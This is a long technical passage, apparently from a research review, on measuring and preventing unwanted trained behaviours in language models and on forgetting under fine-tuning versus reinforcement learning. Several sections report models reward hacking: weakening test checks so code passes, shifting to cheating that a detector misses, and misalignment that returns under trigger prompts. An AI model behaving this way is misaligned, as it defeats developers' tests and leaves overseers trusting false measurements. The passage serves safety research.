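The formula assumes independent responses. Suppose the tester takes 100 responses to each of 20 prompts. If each prompt either always or never produces the behaviour, the 2,000 responses contain only 20 independent observations, and the highest plausible share of such prompts is 14%, not 0.15%. One response to each of 2,000 different prompts is much more informative. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompt that the tester sampled, so English questions, however many, cannot rule out a habit that appears only in Hindi.

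The limit often needs two further corrections. If the detector identifies only 80% of true cases, the limit rises to 3.75/n. If the tester checks ten contexts and wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold, each limit becomes 5.3/n, or 0.53% for 1,000 responses per context.

The tester can calculate the probability of an exact phrase at a fixed position, such as "Let's untangle this" at the start of an answer, by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in the phrase. This works even if the phrase is too rare to appear in any sampled answer, but it doesn't count rewordings.

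### A test protocol

Before testing, the developer should write down what counts as the behaviour, which contexts matter, and what rate would be acceptable. The developer also needs to run the tests on two earlier versions of the model, one from just before the removal to check that the tests can detect the behaviour, and one from before the model acquired the behaviour to measure how often it occurs without the old training.

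| Test | What changes | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Nothing: new prompts of the kind used in the removal | 3,000 prompts, one response each |
| New context | Language, script, wording, system prompt, tools, length of conversation, and any known trigger | 1,000 prompts per context |
| Reminder | The prompt mentions the old reward or resembles the old training environment | 1,000 prompts |
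| Unrelated training | A copy of the model receives the next training planned for it | 1,000 prompts at each of several points, in three runs |
| Retraining | A copy receives the old reward or examples again | 500 prompts at each of many points, in three runs |

The sample sizes are starting points. The first rules out rates above about 0.1%, but a behaviour that could do serious harm calls for a larger sample. In the retraining test, the tester compares curves rather than checking for a rate of zero, and 500 responses measure a rate near 50% to within about 4 percentage points. The tester should also run the last two tests on the model as it was before it acquired the behaviour, using the same data, learning rate and batch size. If the behaviour is dangerous, the developer can run the retraining test on a harmless habit planted and removed by the same method, although the result may not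 fully carry over to the dangerous behaviour.

Developers should run the first three tests before the retraining test because they do not change the weights. If the behaviour appears in one of them, the developer can add prompts of that kind to the removal data, repeat the removal, and test again with new prompts. If the model relearns the behaviour in the retraining test faster than a model that never had it learns it, this suggests that the removal only suppressed the behaviour. Suppression may be acceptable if nobody will train the model further, but not if the developer plans to release the weights.

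The final claim should state the conditions along with the result, as in "The behaviour did not occur in 3,000 responses to 3,000 English coding questions, which rules out a rate above 0.1% for such questions. It occurred twice in 1,000 responses in Hindi. We did not test for it after further training."

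## Predicting which other behaviours further training will weaken

Training an assistant to draft contracts, or to stop saying "Let's untangle this", may also make it write worse code, refuse fewer dangerous requests or lose its friendly tone. These side effects occur because the training changes weights that the assistant's other behaviours also depend on.

Such losses range from negligible to severe. Several recent studies examine whether reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and why. Their findings affect which method a developer should use to remove a behaviour and what else to check afterwards.

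### Comparing models that have learned equally much

A fair comparison of how much models forget has to account for how much each one learned, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, varying the learning rate and other settings. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

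The researchers then tested every model on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions. For each method, they plotted the score on the new task against the average score on the old benchmarks and drew a curve through the best trade-offs. With GRPO, the old scores hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old benchmarks. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when they tested it on opening and closing drawers.

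### Two policies with the same reward

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model. Many policies can earn the same reward, and some are much closer to the original model than others. Suppose an assistant can answer a sum in three ways, and the grader checks only whether the answer is correct:

| | Before training | Nearby policy | Distant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
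| Correct, friendly tone | 40% | 76% | 5% |
| Correct, clipped tone | 10% | 19% | 90% |
| Wrong | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.83 | 1.76 |

The divergence here is KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the original model. It averages log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)] over the original model's responses, so it is large when training has made those responses unlikely. The nearby policy keeps friendly and clipped answers in their original ratio of four to one. The distant policy loses the friendly tone, although the reward never required that change. SFT would produce something like the distant policy if another model had written all the examples in a clipped tone.

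Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearby policy because it can reinforce only what the model already produces. If a developer samples answers from the model and discards the wrong ones, four-fifths of the remaining answers are friendly. The distribution of these remaining answers has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any distribution that contains only correct answers. (This divergence is measured in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), but among policies with 5% wrong answers, the nearby policy in the table is the closest in both directions.) Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeatedly sampling answers, discarding the wrong ones and fitting the model to the rest leads to the closest policy that always earns the reward.

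Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, and ordinary updates also favour whichever good answer is already more common. Under the update rule from Geodesic's toy model, the assistant would reach a reward of 0.95 with about 88.5% friendly answers and 6.5% clipped ones. Its divergence would be 0.88, close to the minimum of 0.83. The clipped tone would have become rarer even though the grader never penalised it, so a policy can stay close to the original overall while a less common behaviour fades.

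### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

To test the link between divergence and forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task small enough to repeat the training hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to identify whether handwritten digits were even or odd. It answered the even-or-odd task with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 had five correct labels. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

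One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used two labels for each parity. The trade-offs differed, but plotting forgetting against KL divergence on the digits put the SFT and reinforcement learning results on a single curve. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The amount of weight change explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in internal activity explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

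Divergence would be a convenient predictor because measuring it requires only prompts from the new task, not a list of everything the model might forget. But more intense training might simply increase both divergence and forgetting, so the researchers changed the divergence directly in a further experiment. For each image, they used the network's original probabilities for the five correct labels to calculate the distribution over those labels that was closest to the original policy. They then drew SFT labels from this "oracle" distribution. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy.

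The oracle result is good evidence that SFT does not have to forget more than reinforcement learning, and that the choice of examples affects how much it forgets. The researchers could calculate the best labels only because the task had ten possible outputs. For a language model, nobody can list every correct answer and its probability. It is more practical to train one copy of the original model with reinforcement learning, then train another copy to imitate it. When Shenfeld and colleagues tried this, SFT matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

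### Negative examples or the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning might protect old abilities because it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data) or because it makes bad answers (negative examples) less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai and co-workers credited the negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2026), by Howard Chen and co-workers, instead emphasises on-policy data.

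The chemistry task allowed Shenfeld and colleagues to separate the two:

| Method | Uses the model's own answers | Pushes down bad answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce, which reinforces only correct samples | Yes | No | Low |
| SFT | No | No | High |
| SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO | No | Yes | High |

On-policy sampling, not negative examples, explained the difference in this test. The test covered one task and one model, and SimPO's bad answers came from a different model, so they may have been answers the trained model would rarely give. Penalising the model's own mistakes could still affect forgetting in other settings.

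A smaller experiment supports the view that the source of training text matters. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on school mathematics. After a deliberately harsh SFT run, the model kept only 83% of its original score on two unrelated benchmarks. Nie then used this damaged model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy began an answer, the teacher wrote a short continuation, and the copy learned to imitate it. The copy ended up better at mathematics than its teacher and kept 95% of its score on the unrelated benchmarks. But using the model's own text did not guarantee success. When the teacher supplied only probabilities for the next token, the mathematics score fell from 44.8% to 4.0%.

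### What another model's examples overwrite

Outside examples could cause damage by contradicting predictions the model makes with high confidence. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases "confident conflicts" and gives the example of a model that predicts "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron".

When the model gives the next word in an example a probability of only 0.1%, SFT raises that word's score by almost the same amount however it has distributed the remaining probability. If the model gives another word 98%, the update lowers that other word's score by nearly as much, which works directly against something the model has learned. If the model is unsure and has spread its probability over a thousand words, the update lowers each of their scores only slightly.

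To test whether such conflicts cause forgetting, Diao and colleagues left out the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks, but the model also learned the new task less well, so some of the reduction in forgetting could have come from learning less. Leaving out the same number of random tokens would help to separate this effect from that of removing the conflicts.

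Their proposed method, EAFT, instead gives each token a weight that rises with the model's uncertainty. The next table shows the average mathematics score after training on 19,000 solutions, followed by the change in the average of three general benchmarks:

| Model | SFT | SFT with a KL penalty | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4 / −4.6 | 69.0 / −1.5 | 69.3 / −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.5 / −3.2 | 53.6 / −3.9 | 65.5 / −1.1 |
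| GLM4-9B | 40.1 / −6.0 | 36.7 / −6.1 | 39.4 / −3.9 |

EAFT lost less general ability than SFT on all three models, and scored at most one point below it in mathematics. The KL penalty helped on only one of the models. This is some evidence against the idea that limiting the divergence is enough, although the scores do not show how much the penalty reduced it.

Fine-tuning on correct answers can also cause forgetting, because SFT teaches the examples' style as well as their content. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove this for a simple classifier that can express each answer in several ways. Suppose it can say "yes" or "yep", and "no" or "nope". The right answer to some question is no, and the classifier's content score favours no by 0.5. Training on examples that prefer "yep" to "yes" has added 1.0 to the score for "yep", while "nope" has gained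 only 0.2. The classifier then wrongly says "yep", because 1.0 is more than the combined 0.7 (0.5 + 0.2) in favour of "nope".

In Liang and colleagues' proof, the classifier starts with perfect accuracy and no preference for any style. SFT on a new task causes errors on the old one if the new prompts differ in a particular way and the teacher prefers one style more strongly for one answer than for the other. Reinforcement learning causes no errors, because it rewards every style equally and its updates leave the styles balanced. The proof uses exact average updates. Real language models start with strong preferences, which reinforcement learning can amplify, so the error-free result will not fully apply to them.

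The conflict and style explanations for forgetting overlap. Text in an unfamiliar style contains many words that conflict with the model's confident predictions, while the model's own answers contain fewer of these conflicts and less unfamiliar style. A developer could test the two explanations against each other by rewriting the same correct examples in the model's usual style. If forgetting fell only in proportion to the number of confident conflicts removed, style would have no separate effect.

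### A model with one old behaviour and one new one

The two-mode model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, which mixes an old behaviour with a new one, illustrates a different kind of loss, in which the old behaviour stays intact but the model stops choosing it. Let β be the share of old responses. If old and new responses never overlap and SFT uses only new examples, the loss is

log [1 / (1 − β)] + a term for how well the model imitates the new responses

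The first term is smallest when β is zero, so SFT drives the old behaviour's share towards zero even if the model already produces both types perfectly. Without overlap, the log-odds of the old behaviour fall at a rate proportional to β, so the decline slows as the behaviour becomes rare. With a step size of 1, the share takes about 21 time units to fall from 50% to 5% and about 180 more to reach 0.5%, so a short run can leave a substantial share of the old behaviour.

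Mixing old examples into the training data changes where the decline stops, so if 10% of the examples show the old behaviour, its share settles at 10%. The paper's proof that reinforcement learning preserves the old share assumes a target that includes the old behaviour. A KL penalty towards the original model can supply such a target, but Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, so the proof does not explain their results. Even with a suitable target, finite batches can miss a rare behaviour.

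The two-mode model suits habits that compete on the same prompt. For example, an assistant that learns to answer every greeting formally has to stop answering some of them casually. The model fits less well when training an assistant in chemistry makes it worse at coding, because chemistry answers do not replace code as responses to the same request. The model also implies that two runs with the same gain in the new behaviour must have lost the same share of the old one. Experiments on tuning have found very different losses at nearly equal gains, so lost share cannot fully explain why old behaviours weaken.

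### When less forgetting comes with more drift

Two studies from May 2026 give reason to doubt that distance from the original model is enough to predict forgetting. In Nie's experiment, the harshly trained model had a drift score of 0.01093 and kept 83% of its performance on the unrelated benchmarks. The copy that learned from it drifted almost equally far, with a score of 0.01092, but kept 95%. A reinforcement learning run scored 0.01098 and kept 99%.

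Nie measured drift by comparing features of the words in the models' answers. Two models can use similar words and still differ greatly in the probabilities they assign, so the result does not directly contradict the findings on KL divergence. But it does rule out the simpler word-based measure as a reliable warning.

The other study, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), examined attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. To find which heads its answers depended on, they replaced the activity of some heads with the activity those heads had on an altered question, for example one about a different molecule. They searched for a small set of heads, which they call a circuit, where replacing the activity made the model give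 the altered question's answer.

The original circuit contained 297 heads. The circuit found after SFT included 52% of them, and the one found after reinforcement learning included 68%. The model trained with reinforcement learning also forgot less, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changed the model's outputs while preserving more of the computation behind them than SFT did.

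Several features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The researchers measured KL divergence on the old benchmarks, but Shenfeld and colleagues' rule uses KL divergence on the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They examined circuits for chemistry questions, but the forgetting was in other abilities. Some overlap between circuits would also occur by chance. The SFT circuit had about 265 of the model's 576 heads, and a random set of that size would include, on average, 46% of the original circuit, not far below the observed 52%. For reinforcement learning, the overlap expected by chance is 51%, and the observed overlap was 68%. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how much of the difference between circuits comes from the search itself.

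### How much of the gap comes from tuning

The most serious challenge to these comparisons is that researchers may have trained the SFT models too aggressively. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with two SFT settings: a learning rate of 0.00005 with batches of 64, and a learning rate of 0.00001 with batches of 16. The first scored 67.4% on the new task and the second 66.3%, but on six older benchmarks the first lost 10.7 points on average and the second only 1.4. A developer who chose the setting with the higher new-task score would have gained 1.1 points on that task and lost 9.3 more points, on average, on the older benchmarks.

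Joshi and colleagues also reran four experiments from *Retaining by Doing*. In each cell of the following table, the first number is the gain on the new task, in percentage points, and the second is the average change on five other tasks:

| Model and new task | SFT, settings from the earlier paper's script | SFT, lower learning rate and smaller batches | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
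| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Changing the two settings closed the whole gap in forgetting for the 8-billion-parameter model and more than four-fifths of it for the smaller model, which still forgot less with GRPO. GRPO had only one setting per experiment, so further tuning might have improved its results too.

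Most of the paper compares SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that does not use rewards. In SDFT, the model writes an answer without seeing the example. A slowly updated copy of the model does see the example, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions at each step of its own answer. When Joshi and colleagues chose settings for both gain and retention, SFT was competitive on chemistry and tool use. SDFT did better on questions from the American bar exam, where it gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3 with an allowed loss of 3 points on the older tasks. SDFT also worked over a wider range of learning rates, although it still caused a great deal of forgetting at the highest ones.

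The objection applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, which had already tried many settings and compared the best trade-offs. Its SFT settings included learning rates as low as 0.00001 and batches as small as 16. It also repeated the chemistry experiment with SFT on models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and reported that high accuracy still required substantial forgetting. Joshi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and chemistry questions from the same collection, but gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. Differences in the example answers or the benchmarks might explain the conflict. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported in the original SDFT paper, and did not find out why.

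Nie's results support the tuning objection. A mild SFT run raised the mathematics score from 44.8% to 51.2% with no average loss on the other benchmarks, while the reinforcement learning run reached only 47.2%. Training on outside examples can therefore preserve old abilities. On-policy training still seems to offer more room for error. Its remaining advantage is clearest in the smallest Llama model and in tasks such as the bar exam, where SFT could make large gains only by forgetting more.

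### Whether refusals and tone survive as well as abilities

Most of the evidence concerns abilities, such as solving problems or writing code. Trained habits, such as refusing dangerous requests, may be more fragile. A model can become more likely to answer these requests even if it keeps the knowledge it needs to recognise them.

Joshi and colleagues measured this directly. One test measured resistance to jailbreaks, and another measured how well the model refused harmful prompts. A separate model judged the responses. The scores below, out of 100, are for the settings that gave the best combined gain and retention:

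| Model and new task | Jailbreaks: before | After SFT | After SDFT | Harmful prompts: before | After SFT | After SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chemistry | 21.5 | 18.0 | 13.4 | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 21.5 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bar exam | 21.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chemistry | 32.8 | 24.9 | 19.0 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
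| Qwen2.5-14B, tool use | 32.8 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 79.8 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, bar exam | 32.8 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 79.8 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

Both safety scores fell in every case, although none of the new tasks involved safety. Jailbreak resistance fell most, and the larger model lost more than half of its original score after SFT on the bar exam. A developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the damage, because the larger model's score on that benchmark barely changed and no model in the table lost more than 1.1 points.

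On-policy training did not reliably protect these habits either. In four of the six comparisons, the model resisted jailbreaks less after SDFT than after SFT. This does not show what GRPO would do, because SDFT is not reinforcement learning and the learning rates differed in five of the six comparisons. The GRPO reruns included the same two safety tests among the five other tasks, but the average over those tasks can hide a loss on either test. For example, an average fall of 2 points could be a 10-point fall in jailbreak resistance with no change on the other four tasks.

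Further training can also bring back a trained-out behaviour as a side effect. Training GPT-OSS-20B on unrelated mathematics and coding examples weakened its habit of ignoring misleading cues, and it began cheating again.

None of Joshi and colleagues' benchmarks scores tone. The experiments on style suggest that SFT changes tone easily, because every example has a tone and SFT trains the model to imitate the whole text. Training an assistant on a thousand correct but curt contract clauses also teaches it to be curt. Reinforcement learning doesn't directly affect tone if the grader doesn't score it, but it can still reinforce a tone that happens to accompany good answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, began to mix languages even though neither of its rewards was for doing so. Tone therefore needs its own test under both methods.

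### What to measure before and during a run

Before training, the developer should list the behaviours the model must keep and score the current model on each. The list should include tasks in which the model writes complete answers. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues' models lost 20 to 49 points on such tasks, but only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice benchmarks. A model that still chooses the right answer to a coding question but can no longer write a working program may still have the knowledge but be unable to use it.

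Measuring a habit requires prompts that give the model a chance to show it. For refusals, these should include harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that merely look dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would pass the first two tests. For tone, a judge can compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. Small samples will miss moderate changes. With 300 prompts, a refusal rate near 75% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction.

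The developer can also check the SFT examples by calculating the current model's probability and uncertainty for each token. Many tokens where the model confidently predicts something different suggest that the examples will overwrite existing habits. Some of these conflicts are necessary. For example, if an assistant always opens with "Let's untangle this" and the developer wants to remove the phrase, the examples have to conflict with the model's confident prediction. Other conflicts come from unrelated differences in wording, format and tone, which the developer can remove by having the model write its own corrected answers or by editing the examples to match its usual style.

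Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing the learning rate with a few trial runs, starting with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate. If the older abilities fall by more than 2 points on average, the developer tries a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. The developer then picks the run with the highest sum of gain and retention, and checks whether larger batches improve it. When the researchers applied this procedure to their existing results, it needed four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but for the bar exam it found one that scored 2.7 points below the best.

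Testing every old ability in every trial can take a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and harmful prompts, led to the same choice of settings as all nine. The final model still needs the full set, because an average score can hide the loss of one important behaviour.

The developer should repeat the shorter tests at several checkpoints, starting early in the run. Severe forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments began early, so stopping a little sooner would not have prevented it. Neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes clearly indicated it.

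KL divergence on the new task is a useful additional measurement. The developer samples responses from the original model once, then calculates at each checkpoint how much less likely the current model finds them:

estimated KL = average of [log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x)]

Divergence can be high even when training has worked as intended. Reducing the opening "Let's untangle this" from 95% to 5% of answers requires a divergence of at least 2.65 on those prompts. Divergence is most informative when comparing two runs that have reduced the phrase equally. The run with the lower divergence has probably changed the model's other behaviour less, and testing the behaviours on the list directly would show whether it has.

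If one of those behaviours weakens, the developer can lower the learning rate or mix examples of the behaviour into the training data. Responding early is better because the representations behind a behaviour often decay later than the behaviour itself, so retraining may still restore it quickly.

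## Keeping an unwanted behaviour from being learned

Removing a learned behaviour can damage others, so a developer who notices an unwanted behaviour during training may do better to stop it then. In the two-response model, reversing the reward when a phrase appears in 50% of responses reduces it to 5% in about 25 time units, compared with 1,040 if the reward is reversed when the phrase appears in 99.9%. Acting early also keeps the behaviour out of data that later models will imitate, which OpenAI failed to do with the goblins.

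Preventing a behaviour is not always less work than removing it. SFT removed most of the cheating from GPT-OSS-20B in about 94 updates, whereas some preventive measures complicate every update of a long run. Prevention also requires the developer to anticipate the behaviour or detect at least some cases of it. The extra work is most worthwhile when the behaviour would otherwise become saturated, or when removal might only suppress it and later training might revive it.

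The available measures have different effects on persistence:

| Measure | What the developer does during training | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the reward | Stops scoring the behaviour above its alternatives | The reward no longer strengthens the behaviour |
| Filtering | Leaves out examples or rollouts that contain it | The model does not learn it from them |
| Penalising | Deducts points when a detector flags it | The behaviour stays rare |
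| Inoculation prompting | Asks for it in the training prompts | The model shows it only on request |
| Preventative steering | Pushes the model's internal activity towards it, and stops after training | The weights change less to produce it |
| Gradient routing | Confines updates from detected cases to extra parameters | Deleting those parameters removes it |

### Correcting the reward and filtering the data

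If a grader favours goblins, the most direct remedy is to remove that preference, but finding out what a grader favours is hard. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a network to distinguish a model's responses after reward training from its responses before, and use the network's score as an estimate of the reward. They then split the score into features and look for those that contribute unusually heavily to known examples of cheating. The estimates correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or above. The method needs a model that has already been through reward training, so it comes too late for that run, but the results could help a developer correct the reward before the next one.

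Filtering works well when it catches everything. Khalifa and colleagues prevented a model from learning to cheat by removing every cheating example from its imitation data. Most filters miss some bad examples, and these can have effects that ordinary tests don't reveal. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the coding examples, the rate was 25.0% after training on 90% insecure code and 22.3% after training on 20%, so reducing the share of bad examples barely helped under that prompt.

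The cue for misaligned behaviour can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Developers should therefore test a model trained on imperfectly filtered data with prompts that resemble the examples the filter was meant to catch.

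### How a penalty can displace cheating

Penalties also depend on detecting the behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied detectors that always miss certain forms of cheating. In one of their toy tasks, a model with 135 million parameters answers short questions about everyday objects and earns 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it also earns 0.1 points for each intensifier it uses ("indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite"). Using intensifiers stands in for cheating, and the detector recognises all of them except "indeed".

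The table shows the rewards for four answers to "What color is a banana?" In the last column, flagged answers lose 10 points, the penalty Ward and colleagues chose for this task.

| Answer | Correctness | Intensifier | Total | Flagged? | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
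| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 |

With the penalty, answers with "indeed" get the highest reward. As flagged answers become rare, more groups contain only plain answers and answers with "indeed". Their rewards differ by only 0.1 points, but GRPO magnifies this difference by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The model consistently used "indeed" when trained with the penalty, whereas it often used both "indeed" and "actually" when trained without it.

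Discarding flagged rollouts had a similar effect to penalising them. Across six toy tasks, models trained either way still cheated, almost entirely in ways the detector missed.

Ward and colleagues found the same displacement in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on the arithmetic puzzles of Countdown-Code. After an imitation stage like the one Khalifa and colleagues used, the model cheated in 4.7% of its responses. The detector recognised only one form of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. Reward training without any countermeasure led the model to do this in most of its responses. A penalty eliminated this form, so a developer who relied on the detector would have measured a cheating rate of zero. However, in about 26% of responses the model now removed the part of the test that checks whether each number is used exactly once, and the total for all forms of cheating was about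 28%.

Penalties of other sizes gave similar results. But Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which penalties fail in this way, so their experiments cannot show how often this failure happens in practice.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts but not when the model is in use. Two studies introduced the method in October 2025, both using supervised fine-tuning.

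Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish without the instruction, though it still often wrote in capitals. In another test, half the solutions were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced about 60% Spanish and 40% French answers, but when the Spanish half included the instruction, the model answered reliably in French.

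The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training datasets, including one of insecure code. The resulting models rarely gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They still showed the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code, because the instruction had targeted only general malice.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. In the two-response model, for example, SFT on Spanish answers raises the log-odds of Spanish at the rate η(1 − p). If the model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish (p = 0.01), the rate is 0.99η. If the request raises that chance to 95%, the rate falls to 0.05η, about a twentieth of that.

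Two further experiments support this explanation. Misalignment did not fall when an instruction resembled an effective one but left out the flaw in the code. Tan and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish at keeping the model from learning to answer in Spanish, although a similar instruction for capital letters had a weaker effect.

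In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still learn the intended skill. They trained Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by passing only the visible test. They tried four inoculation prompts, one of which asked for code that passed the visible test but failed on anything else. With two of the prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training. It had probably learned to follow instructions and write valid code without adopting the cheating. The method also reduced flattery in a small model learning mathematics, hostility in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

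Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions produced any cheating beforehand, so a developer could not have used this test to choose between them. Wording also mattered in the flattery experiment, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Preliminary results suggested that longer training weakened the protection in two of the four settings. Two of the six models also became more willing to misbehave when asked.

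Later results are mixed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models rarely learned to correct a user's mistake on a rebuilt version of the mathematics task from the flattery experiment. For a behaviour like sycophancy, the model has to give the right response as well as stop giving the bad one.

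### Inoculation during reward training

In reward training, the request affects which rollouts the model samples. In the two-response model without division by the standard deviation, the push towards cheating is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of rollouts that cheat. A request that raises p from 1% to 50% therefore makes the push about 25 times as strong. Inoculation works only if the model associates what it learns with the request. The model may also practise honest solutions less, because it samples fewer of them.

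Some evidence suggests that the method can work under these conditions. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which used the reinforcement learning of a production model and reported that the method reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90%. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the study by Wichers and colleagues, notes that general requests worked well in the MacDiarmid study, while SFT needed specific ones. Being able to use general requests would make the method more useful for reward training, since developers often can't predict how a model will cheat.

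### Behaviours that return with the prompt

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that the model may still learn the behaviour and show it only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. When a question used the same format as those answers, the resulting models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" greatly reduced this in nine of ten runs when the models had no system prompt. In those nine, restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The models also gave the name at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the outcome depends heavily on the wording.

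Training on the model's own answers can reduce this problem. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. They then put the same prompt before unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if trained on another model's. Prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning no longer caused any misalignment when the model had been trained on its own answers. The benefit also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

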